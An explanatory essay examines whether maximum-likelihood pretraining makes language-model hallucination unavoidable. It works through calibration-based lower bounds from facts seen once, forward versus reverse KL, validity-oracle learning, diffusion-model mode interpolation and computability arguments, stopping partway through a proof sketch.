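# Does likelihood training make hallucination unavoidable, and is preference-based fine-tuning the remedy?

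## What likelihood training is and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by drawing one word after another from such probabilities, and some of what they write is fluent, specific and false. This is usually called hallucination, though many writers prefer "fabrication". Since 2024 several researchers have published theorems that attribute hallucination to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They argue that a model that imitates the text well enough must produce some false sentences, even if every sentence in the text was true. This argument easily leads to the view that a model needs a second kind of training, on judgements of its own answers. How far the theorems support that view depends on what the first stage optimises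 and on how "hallucination" and "unavoidable" are defined.

### A probability for every text

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words. (The difference does not matter for the argument, so "word" will do.) Write $\hat p(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to a text $x$, and $p(x)$ for the probability of that text in the language the model should imitate. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the words before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, and Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, build their account on this identity:

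$$\log \hat p(w_1 \dots w_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \hat p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

In a three-word text, a model might give the first word probability 1/2, the second 1/5 given the first, and the third 1/10 given the first two. The whole text then has probability 1/100, the product of the three. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and they add up to 4.6, the negative natural logarithm of 1/100.

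Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum as large as possible over the training text. Researchers usually state the same objective the other way up, as a loss to minimise, and call the loss cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

This loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to text drawn from the true distribution. In practice, the training text stands in for that distribution. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution $\hat p$ equals the true distribution $p$, and the forward KL divergence is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that minimum.

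Predicting the next word and modelling whole documents are therefore the same objective. Because any distribution over documents can be expressed as next-word predictions, Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one word at a time cannot be the statistical cause of hallucination. It is a popular explanation because a model that has produced "Adam Kalai was born on" without knowing the date has no truthful way to continue. But a model that produced each sentence whole would still have to divide its probability among all the sentences that give Kalai a birthday. Kalai and Vempala do allow that word-by-word generation could cause hallucination for computational reasons. A printer can print a book word by word in a single pass, but hardly anyone writes one that way, and the transformer networks behind current models may have similar difficulty.

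The identity also means that the same model can both suggest the next word and compose text, two tasks with different standards. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. On a phone keyboard, "sandwich" and "salad" are both good suggestions after "tuna". But a program that composes such sentences from nothing will write mostly false ones. Pretraining optimises the model to predict the next word, and people then use it to compose text.

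### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a large corpus, and it produces the base model. Post-training is everything after that. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to give those responses high probability. This is still likelihood training, with the same objective as pretraining applied to different text.

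Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the objective. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and can therefore score any response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model (the "policy") so that its responses earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons but no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Both methods are forms of preference-based fine-tuning, and unlike pretraining, both use responses that somebody has marked as worse.

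### A plausible falsehood

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a strong open-source model, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer with the day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. They used DeepSeek's chat app, which serves a post-trained model, so the example shows a fabrication that persisted after post-training, while the paper's theorems are about the base model.

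OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models, which is the sense relevant to the theorems. The formal version divides a set of plausible texts into valid ones and errors. The hallucination rate is the total probability that the model gives to the errors. For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Counting "I don't know" as valid is a substantive choice because it means a model can always avoid error by abstaining, that is, by refusing to give a specific answer.

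The word "plausible" excludes nonsense. Older definitions from translation and summarisation research included it. Huang and colleagues report that the field has typically applied the term "hallucination" to output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source. But gibberish is a different failure. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and which dominated the 1980s and 1990s, had little trouble with hallucination because, as Kalai and Vempala remark, they mostly generated gibberish. Large base models seldom misspell a word or leave a bracket open, but they do make up facts such as people's birthdays.

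Falsehoods copied from the training text also need separate treatment. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory it was trained on many times does output a plausible falsehood, but explaining this doesn't require a theorem. The theorems therefore assume that the training text has no errors, so that $p$ gives no probability to any false statement. This assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the conclusion harder to reach. If training on error-free text leads to false output, one would expect training on text with errors to lead to more.

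A closed-domain hallucination is an error against a document that the user has supplied. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. In an open-domain hallucination, as in the birthday example, the model has no document and answers from what it learned in training. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain errors must occur, since anyone who can check a summary against its source can filter out the bad summaries. This argument applies in principle, though checking long documents reliably is hard in practice. The theorems are therefore about open-domain hallucination.

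The related terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are more confusing than helpful, because papers define them differently. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination is one that the source can neither confirm nor refute, so it might be true. For Kalai and colleagues, it is one that contradicts the training data or the world. Their example of an intrinsic error comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the prompt itself shows that there is only 1.

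Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace such disagreements to an unstated choice of what counts as true. For example, a model might be given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call that a hallucination and a question-answering researcher may not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should specify its reference world and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. This is easy for the birthday example, since the reference is the actual date.

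They also propose reserving "hallucination" for output that reflects a wrong picture of the world, and excluding cases in which training has taught an uncertain model to sound sure. The three birthdays could well be such cases. Yet their formal definition considers only whether the output contains a claim that is false in the reference world, so all three dates count as hallucinations. The theorems also use a test of the output. This is useful because a definition that depended on the model's internal state couldn't be used to count hallucinations until someone had established what that state was.

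### What a calibrated forecaster gets right

Most of the theorems depend on calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave the standard illustration, a weather forecaster, in 1982. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the same holds for her other percentages.

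Calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, even though the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A forecaster who is always certain and always right is also calibrated.

Suppose a base model's training text contains many people's names but none of their birthdays, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability for each person. The model is calibrated, since about one in 365 of those dates is correct. But when it completes the sentence "she was born on" by drawing a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Nearly all of its statements are false even though its probabilities are as good as the evidence allows. It could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but if such sentences in the training text continue with a date, a model that fits the text will continue with a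 date too.

Calibration is more complicated for language because one fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are calibrated word by word, and that one can infer little from this about the facts they state. They therefore call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear, on average, at the same rate in naturally occurring language. The theorems include the gap between this probability and this rate as a miscalibration term, written $\delta$ in the later papers.

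### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Writers who call hallucination unavoidable may mean that false output has a probability above zero, that it occurs at a substantial rate, or that no system of any kind can escape it. These claims need different evidence, but the literature conflates them. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that models predict plausible sequences without verifying them and concludes that nobody can eliminate hallucinations completely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that hallucinations are structurally unavoidable because no finite model can approximate every computable function. The two premises are largely unrelated, and neither establishes how often hallucinations occur.

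A model that gives every string some probability gives some to false strings, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge. This point is close to trivial, because if the total probability of false strings were one in a trillion, no user would notice.

The statistical theorems support the claim about a substantial rate of hallucination. According to these theorems, a calibrated base model will fabricate certain kinds of facts at a rate that can be estimated from the training data, roughly the share of such facts that appear there exactly once. The result applies only to calibrated models and only to some kinds of facts. It covers birthdays, but it gives no reason to expect errors about the capitals of countries, which the training text repeats many times. Kalai and Vempala caution that, despite their paper's title, the result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

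Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that hallucination is unavoidable for every system, using a much broader definition of the term. They assume a ground-truth function $f$ that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from $f$ on at least one input. Arithmetic errors therefore count, as does "I don't know" wherever $f$ has another answer.

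The proof is a diagonal argument, which Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. We list all the models in some class that a program can enumerate, each at every stage of its training, and we list all possible inputs. We define $f$ so that its answer to the first input differs from the first model's, its answer to the second input differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list then disagrees with $f$ on at least one input. A variation makes $f$ differ on the $k$-th input from all of the first $k$ models, so each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Since the list can consist of a single model, every computable model has some $f$ that it fails to match.

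The argument is sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. The function $f$ is built from the models' own answers and has no connection to birthdays, case law or any other subject that people ask about. It is also computable, so some program outside the list reproduces it perfectly. Xu and colleagues have shown that no single model is right under every possible ground truth. They describe their result as more general than Kalai and Vempala's, and it does cover more models, because it needs no assumption about calibration or training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which separates the statistical account from the computability account, calls the latter "stronger still". But the result does not establish how often a model errs on the inputs it actually receives. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) emphasizes this point,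 and observes that computers are useful even though there are uncountably many functions that none of them can compute. The comparison is a little loose, because Xu and colleagues' function is computable, but a model can make infinitely many errors and still have a tiny error rate if the inputs that cause them rarely come up.

The dispute is mainly about the substantial rate and whether every system is subject to it. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, disagree with Xu and colleagues on the second point and offer a counterexample. Their system consists of a database of questions and answers connected to a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never states a falsehood, so it never hallucinates in the sense of stating a plausible falsehood. Xu and colleagues' definition also counts failing to give the answer, so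 under it the system hallucinates on nearly every input. I think most users who worry about invented birthdays would say the system doesn't hallucinate.

None of this shows that a base model can avoid hallucinating. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of their paper, describes two more systems that would never state a falsehood: a perfect predictor with $\hat p = p$, trained on an infinite supply of error-free text, and an untrained model that completes everything with "I don't know". The perfect predictor needs more data than anyone will ever have. The untrained model and the database with its calculator avoid error by giving up on imitating the text. Pretraining instead uses a large but finite sample to produce a model that fits ordinary text closely.

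## Why a maximum-likelihood fit gives probability to false outputs

Pretraining uses the log loss to measure how closely a model fits its data. The oldest argument that a close fit by this measure produces falsehoods is about the measure itself. The argument predates large language models and applies to any generator that cannot match its data exactly, whether it produces sentences, images or points on a line.

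### Forward and reverse KL

The forward KL divergence, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the minimum, is an average over true data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}\right]$$

The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions, so it is an average over the model's own output:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \hat p}\left[\ln \frac{\hat p(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

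The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the model equals the true distribution and positive otherwise. The forward KL is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a text that occurs in the language. It has no term for a text that never occurs, because it averages only over texts that do, whereas the reverse KL is infinite if the model gives such a text any probability.

Forward KL still penalises a model for giving probability to impossible texts, because the model's probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a model reproduces the true distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise writes falsehoods. Every true text then has $1-\varepsilon$ times its proper probability, so the forward KL is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. That is 0.01 if 1 per cent of the output is false and 0.69 if half of it is. The formula is the same whether the falsehoods are wrong birthdays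 or random letters. Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* that maximum likelihood measures how much probability falls outside the training data, but not where it falls.

When outputs are large, a model can give most of its probability to bad ones with little effect on its total loss. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) gives the example of a generator that emits white noise 99 per cent of the time and good samples otherwise. With high-dimensional data, its log-likelihood is almost the same as that of a generator whose samples are all good. The noise adds about 4.6 (ln 100) to the loss. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and at 3 bits per value, a good score in 2019, the total loss is about 6,400 in the same units. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures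 but, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) points out, has a poor log-likelihood on new images.

### A truth in two pieces

Suppose the true distribution is uniform on [0,1] and [9,10], with density 1/2 on each piece and zero between them, and the model must be uniform on a single interval. Any interval that leaves out part of either piece gives zero density to data that occur, so its forward KL is infinite. The interval must therefore cover both pieces. The maximum-likelihood fit is the shortest interval that does so, [0,10], with density 1/10. It puts 80 per cent of its probability in the gap, and its forward KL is ln((1/2)/(1/10)) = ln 5.

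The interval [0,1] produces no errors, but its log loss is infinite because it gives zero density to half the data. Its reverse KL is ln(1/(1/2)) = ln 2, and only [9,10] has one as low.

| Model | Invalid samples | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,10] | 80% | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | infinite |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0% | infinite | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Uniform on [0,½] | 0% | infinite | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
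| Uniform on both pieces | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the shorter interval is just as error-free but scores worse, so reverse KL gives some credit for variety. The fourth row is the true distribution, which no single interval can reproduce. More data doesn't fix this misspecification, because a million samples give practically the same interval as a thousand. If the second piece were at [99,100], 98 per cent of the maximum-likelihood model's outputs would be invalid. When the model can use two intervals, both divergences select the same, correct fit.

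### Repairing the fit with a validity oracle

Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, built a theory on a two-dimensional version of this example. The data are spread evenly over an irregular region, and the model must be a uniform distribution on a rectangle. The maximum-likelihood fit is the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, and most of that rectangle may lie outside the valid region. A smaller rectangle could stay inside the region but would miss some of the data.

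Their text example is a corpus that mixes poems by four-year-olds with papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*. A network may learn the papers' style without learning to write a valid proof, and no number of genuine papers would show it the difference between a valid proof and an imitation. If invalid output were penalized heavily enough, the network would do better to write only children's poems.

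Hanneke and colleagues therefore score a generator on both coverage and validity. Coverage is its average loss on true data, with the loss on any one example capped at some maximum $M$. Validity is the probability that a sample from the generator meets a given requirement. The cap keeps the loss finite when a generator leaves out data, but it doesn't solve the problem alone. In the two-interval example, [0,10] has an average loss of ln 10, about 2.3, while [0,1] has a loss of $M/2$. Unless the cap is below about 4.6, [0,10] still has the better coverage, even though 80 per cent of its outputs are errors.

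Validity has to enter as a separate requirement, and the learner needs information about it. In this theory, the information comes from an oracle, which reports for any candidate output whether it is invalid. For formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematicians, the oracle could be the compiler. For sentences it could be a crowd of paid readers. The learner then repeats three steps:

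1. Find the model in the family that best fits the true data while giving zero probability to every output already known to be invalid.
2. Draw outputs from this model and submit them to the oracle.
3. If none is invalid, stop. Otherwise add the invalid ones to the list and start again.

In the two-interval example, the first fit is [0,10], and about four in five of its outputs are invalid. Once those outputs are on the list, no allowed interval can cross the gap, so the second fit lies within [0,1] or [9,10] and the procedure stops. This fit produces no invalid outputs but misses half the data, as any single interval must if it avoids the gap.

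In harder cases the loop might run for a very long time, so the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds, on the order of $M/\varepsilon_1$, and picks the model from one round at random. It returns an output of that model only if some later model could also have produced it. Otherwise, it returns a fixed output known to be valid. A later model's agreement is evidence that an output is valid because later models had to avoid all the failures found before them. For a variant of the problem, Hanneke and colleagues suggest returning a dummy symbol instead of the fixed output, which is effectively abstention.

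Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the tolerated shortfall in coverage against the best fully valid model, $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerated rate of invalid output, and $|Q|$ the number of models in the family. Up to constant factors, the algorithm needs

$$\frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2}\ln|Q| \ \text{ true examples and } \ \frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2\,\varepsilon_2}\ln|Q| \ \text{ queries.}$$

Halving the tolerated error rate doubles the number of queries. This growth is polynomial, which theorists count as efficient, but the number can still be large. For a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, $\ln|Q|$ alone is about 11 billion. Real problems may need far fewer queries than this worst-case bound.

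The guarantee also depends on letting the learner return a model outside the family, as it does when it filters one model's output through others. A learner that must return a member of the family may need exponentially many queries. For uniform distributions over boxes in $d$ dimensions, the number grows as $2^{\Omega(d)}$, even if each coordinate takes only two values. Hanneke and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simpler family, in which every model outputs 0 half the time and one other number the rest of the time. The data are always 0, and the only valid outputs are 0 and one other number. A learner confined to the family has to find that other number by trial and error, while an unconfined learner can output 0 every time.

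The method is also hard to compute. Its first step assumes a subroutine that finds the best fit avoiding all known failures, and nobody has an exact one for large neural networks. If only, say, 95 per cent of outputs must be valid, a second algorithm still needs only polynomially many examples and queries, but it may take impractically long to run. The paper left open whether a fast one exists. The result still set the pattern for later theorems on negative examples, because the repair uses judgements of the model's own outputs, which likelihood training never collects.

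### Is likelihood the wrong objective?

*How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) had already drawn the more radical conclusion that likelihood is the wrong objective for a generator meant to produce realistic samples. Huszár argues that people find a sample poor if it would be surprising in nature, so a generator should minimise the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over its own output. A generator could do that by always producing the single most likely text. Huszár therefore adds a reward for variety, the entropy of the model, which makes the objective exactly the reverse KL.

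If the model is too simple to match the true distribution, a forward KL fit covers every mode (every cluster of likely outputs) and also puts probability on the space between them. He calls this over-generalisation. A reverse KL fit concentrates probability on the largest mode and leaves out the others. The intervals [0,10] and [0,1] are extreme cases of the forward and reverse fits, respectively.

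Reverse KL is hard to use in training, as Huszár concedes, because it requires the true probability of whatever the model produces, and a developer has only samples. Li and Malik (2018) point out in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that if the training set is used as the true distribution, any output outside it makes the reverse KL infinite, so the objective rules out generalisation. They also object to judging generators by the quality of their samples, since a generator can improve its samples by dropping the modes it handles badly. I find both objections convincing against reverse KL as a training objective, but they don't affect Huszár's diagnosis of what forward KL does to a model that is too simple.

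His practical proposal was a generalised form of adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated samples from real ones and the generator learns to make that harder. Lucas and colleagues compared maximum-likelihood and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using the same basic generator architecture. They reported bits per dimension, which is the log loss per colour value on new images, and FID, which is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better for both.

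| Training | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | about 7.0 | 31.4 |
| Likelihood only | 4.4 | 171.0 |
| Both | 4.4 | 58.6 |
| Likelihood only, more flexible model | 3.5 | 112.0 |
| Both, more flexible model | 3.9 | 28.0 |

In the first two rows, likelihood training gives better coverage and much worse pictures, which fits Huszár's account. The fourth row is more informative about the cause. The basic model treats whatever its hidden code misses as independent noise in each pixel, which describes photographs poorly. Lucas and colleagues relaxed this assumption without adding parameters overall, and FID fell from 171 to 112 under the same objective. Misspecification therefore caused part of the damage, but the better model family didn't remove all of it, since the adversarial model still had a better FID. These are small models from 2019, though, and FID doesn't count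 invalid images.

### Images between the modes

Later work on diffusion models does count them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. The direction of each step comes from the score, the gradient of the log-density, which a neural network learns from noisy copies of the training images. The training loss measures the error in predicting noise. This loss is related to a bound on the likelihood but not identical to it, so diffusion models offer an analogy for language models, not a direct test.

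Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, in effect ran the two-interval example with a neural network. They drew 50,000 training points from three narrow bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, trained a diffusion model on them, and generated 100 million samples. Some fell between the curves, where the true distribution has almost no probability. The true score jumps sharply between neighbouring curves, but the network had learned a smooth slope. When they generated samples with the true score in place of the learned one, none fell in between. Such samples became rarer with more training data, and also when one curve was moved further from its neighbour. With a single interval, by contrast, a wider gap means more errors.

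The same thing happened with pictures. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and around 5 per cent of the images it generated repeated a shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, all with five fingers, generated some hands with six to eight. In the shapes experiment, the network interpolated in its internal representation and not between pixels, so text models may conceivably do something similar.

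Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, derive a lower bound for this effect. Take a point at distance $\delta$ from a region of high density. If the learned score has magnitude at most $S$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the log-density cannot fall faster than these limits allow, and

$$\hat p(x) \ge C \exp\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

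where $C$ is the lowest density on the region's edge. A smoother score means a smaller $L$ and hence a higher floor. The bound doesn't show that a sharper score removes the errors, since a lower floor only makes room for a lower density. The experiments are better evidence for that. Stronger regularisation, which limits how complicated a function the network can learn, produced more invalid samples, and so did less training data. A penalty on smoothness during training reduced them, from 22 to 2 per cent on pictures of playing cards and from 71 to 56 per cent on pictures of chessboards. On hands the rate fell to about 5 per cent, but the paper gives the starting point as 11 per cent in one comparison and 23 in another, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

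Two other results in the paper help show how serious the problem is for flexible models. On three bell curves, the unmodified diffusion model put about 0.005 per cent of its samples outside the valid region, compared with 80 per cent for the single interval. On chessboards, 12 per cent of the boards produced by a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, were invalid, compared with 71 per cent for the ordinary diffusion model. Architecture evidently has a large effect on where the stray probability goes, as Lucas and colleagues argued it would.

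### Very flexible networks

The misspecification argument weakens as the model family becomes richer. Huszár notes that minimising either divergence recovers the true distribution if the model can represent it, and Lucas and colleagues note that a separate check on samples is redundant given unlimited capacity and data. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) prove in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* that if the true distribution lies in the model family, minimising the log loss also ensures validity, and a stricter validity requirement only slightly increases the number of samples needed.

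A good fit limits how much probability a model can give to impossible outputs. If their share is $\varepsilon$, the forward KL, which is the model's loss in excess of the minimum achievable, is at least $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, so $\varepsilon$ can be no larger than $1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore limits impossible outputs to 1 per cent. But this is the excess for a whole text, and it adds up over the words. An excess of 0.01 per word becomes 5 over 500 words, and the bound then allows up to 99 per cent of such texts to contain something impossible. Keeping the bound at 1 per cent would require an excess of about 0.00002 per word. Nobody can check this for real text, because the minimum achievable loss is unknown. So a large network might beat every other model on log loss and still make frequent mistakes.

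Older models show the kind of error changing as the model family gets richer. Hanneke and colleagues quote text from a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia markup in 2015. The text links to pages called "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians", and they had to look up whether such pages existed, which would hardly have been necessary with a trigram model's output.

A network with unlimited flexibility would reach the lowest loss on a finite training set by reproducing the training texts in their observed proportions. If those texts were true, it would produce no false statements, but it would also give zero probability to every new sentence. For diffusion models, the corresponding solution has an explicit formula. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a model using the exact score of its training set regenerates the training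 images. Trained networks learn a smoother score, with or without explicit regularisation, and therefore generate points between the training examples. In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a standard model produced 128 near-copies of training images per 1,000 samples, and the most effective forms of smoothing reduced this to 4.

Smoothing produces both six-fingered hands and realistic hands that appear in no training photograph. The trade-off between them isn't strict, since the sharper model of Bhosale and colleagues generated fewer illegal chessboards and also a larger share of legal boards that were absent from its training set. But chess positions obey rules that a network can in principle infer from examples. Likewise, if a million draws leave the interval from 1 to 9 empty, a learner has good reason to treat it as invalid. When the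 training text never mentions a person's birthday, however, the omission isn't evidence against any particular date, and no rule lets the network infer the date from other birthdays. A more flexible network doesn't help with such facts, because the limit is the finite data.

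## The lower bound from facts seen only once

A finite training text omits some facts, such as some people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala use the number of facts that the text states only once to derive a minimum for how much false output a calibrated model must produce. Their proof assumes an idealised world, and most of the idealisations make the model's task easier.

### A world of arbitrary facts

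In this world each document contains at most one "factoid", Kalai and Vempala's word for a specific, plausible claim that may be true or false. Their main example is the sentence about a woman's tuna sandwich, which reports who ate what, when, where and why. True factoids are facts, and false ones are possible hallucinations. The training text consists of $n$ documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution and contains no false factoids. The model then writes documents without a prompt, which rules out trick questions such as a request to name the 15 elves of San Salami.

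The proof requires that there be many more possible hallucinations than facts. This is a reasonable assumption for lunches, because on a given day a person eats only one of thousands of possible combinations of dish and restaurant.

It also needs regularity, which is the more demanding assumption. Regularity means that someone who has read the whole training text has no reason to think one unseen factoid is more likely to be true than another, or to expect it to come up more often. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple world where this holds. The facts are a random sample of all the factoids, ranked in random order, and each is less common than the one before it, down a long tail. Some facts come up constantly and most come up rarely, but the content of a claim gives no clue to whether it is true.

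Strict regularity fails even for lunches. If the text reports a woman's lunch on Tuesday, it rules out every other lunch for her that day, so some unseen factoids are less likely than others. Kalai and Vempala therefore allow a looser version, in which the likeliest unseen factoid may be up to $r$ times as likely as the average one. This multiplies one of the theorem's error terms by $r$. If the text covers half of all lunches, $r$ is about 2. If many people eat the same thing in the same place every day, $r$ becomes too large for the bound to be useful. The bound should weaken in that case, because a model could infer lunches that it had never read about.

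### Calibration over facts

The theorem compares two distributions over factoids, $p$ for how often each one comes up in the language and $g$ for how often the model generates it, in any wording. To check calibration, we group factoids by their probability under $g$. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average probability under $p$.

Suppose a fact comes up with probability 0.4 and a falsehood never does. A model that gives each 0.2 is calibrated on this pair, since 0.2 is the average of 0.4 and 0. A model that gives every factoid the same probability is also calibrated, and so is one with $g = p$. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between $g$ and the group averages, which is how much probability would have to move to turn $g$ into those averages.

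Calibration in this sense is hard to measure, because every possible wording of a fact counts towards its probability. Kalai and Vempala concede that the calculation is intractable for many models, and suggest that experimenters use artificial data in which each fact has one standard description.

### Counting what the sample missed

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn is not in the training sample. It can't be observed directly, but it is simple to estimate.

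Suppose a training text contains ten sentences that state a birthday. Five are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other two come from the obituaries of two different people. If we remove any one sentence, the other nine still mention the person it was about, unless it came from an obituary. Two of the ten sentences are therefore about someone the other nine don't mention, so a reasonable guess is that about a fifth of further sentences will be about someone new.

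This is the Good–Turing estimate: the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, derives it by this leave-one-out argument and notes that it is strictly an unbiased estimate of the expected missing mass for a sample one item smaller, which hardly matters when samples are large. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, trace the method to Alan Turing's wartime work, citing the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to facts and call the result the monofact rate.

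Two of the four people's birthdays in this small text appear exactly once, but the monofact rate is 0.2 because the denominator is the ten sentences, not the four people.

*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* illustrates the estimate's accuracy with five simulated samples, each of 100 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. The true missing mass is known here because it is the share of the 1,000 numbers that do not appear in the sample.

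| Distinct numbers in sample | Numbers seen once | Good–Turing estimate | True missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 86 | 0.86 | 0.907 |
| 98 | 96 | 0.96 | 0.902 |
| 96 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.904 |
| 92 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.908 |
| 95 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.905 |

Individual estimates are off by up to 0.07, but their average, 0.896, is close to the average true value of 0.905. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Given a million samples from any distribution, the estimate has at least a 99 per cent chance of being within 0.008 of the missing mass.

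### The bound

For a regular world, Kalai and Vempala prove that

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with probability at least 99 per cent. The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false factoid, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. The bound holds for any learning algorithm, so a better architecture can't escape it except by giving up calibration.

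The 99 per cent covers the random choice of both the world and the training sample. The choice of world matters because a program with every true lunch already built in would beat the bound in one particular world, though it would fail in nearly all the others. The theorem is about methods that have to learn their facts from the text.

Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunch report something that no other post does. If there are a million posts about lunch, 100,000 possible lunches for each person and day, $r$ is 2, and the model is calibrated, then the third term is 0.006 and the fourth is 0.007. At least 48.7 per cent of the lunches the model reports are therefore false.

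The same formula is useless for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is more than any plausible monofact rate. The constant 300 is so large because the bound must hold with 99 per cent certainty. At 90 per cent, the constant would be 30 and the term would be about 0.08.

When there are several types of fact, the bound applies to each separately, but the 300 is multiplied by the number of types and the last term is slightly larger. The same model can therefore have a high minimum hallucination rate for lunches and no minimum for book titles.

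### Why the bound holds

In the natural order, the facts come first, the facts produce a training text, and the text produces a model. Kalai and Vempala reverse part of this order by drawing the training text first and then drawing the facts from among all the worlds that could have produced that text. Both procedures have exactly the same probabilities, but in the second the model already exists when the unseen facts are drawn, so it can't favour the true ones. The rest of the proof takes three steps.

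1. A calibrated model gives unseen factoids, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the language, and that is the missing mass. Averaging within groups can move some of this probability to facts in the training text. Those facts are few compared with the unseen factoids, however, and on average the loss is at most the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations.
2. Hardly any of the probability on unseen factoids falls on true ones. Under regularity, each unseen factoid has the same small chance of being true, and that chance is again at most the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations. Nearly all of the missing mass therefore becomes false output.
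3. The monofact rate replaces the missing mass, which nobody can observe.
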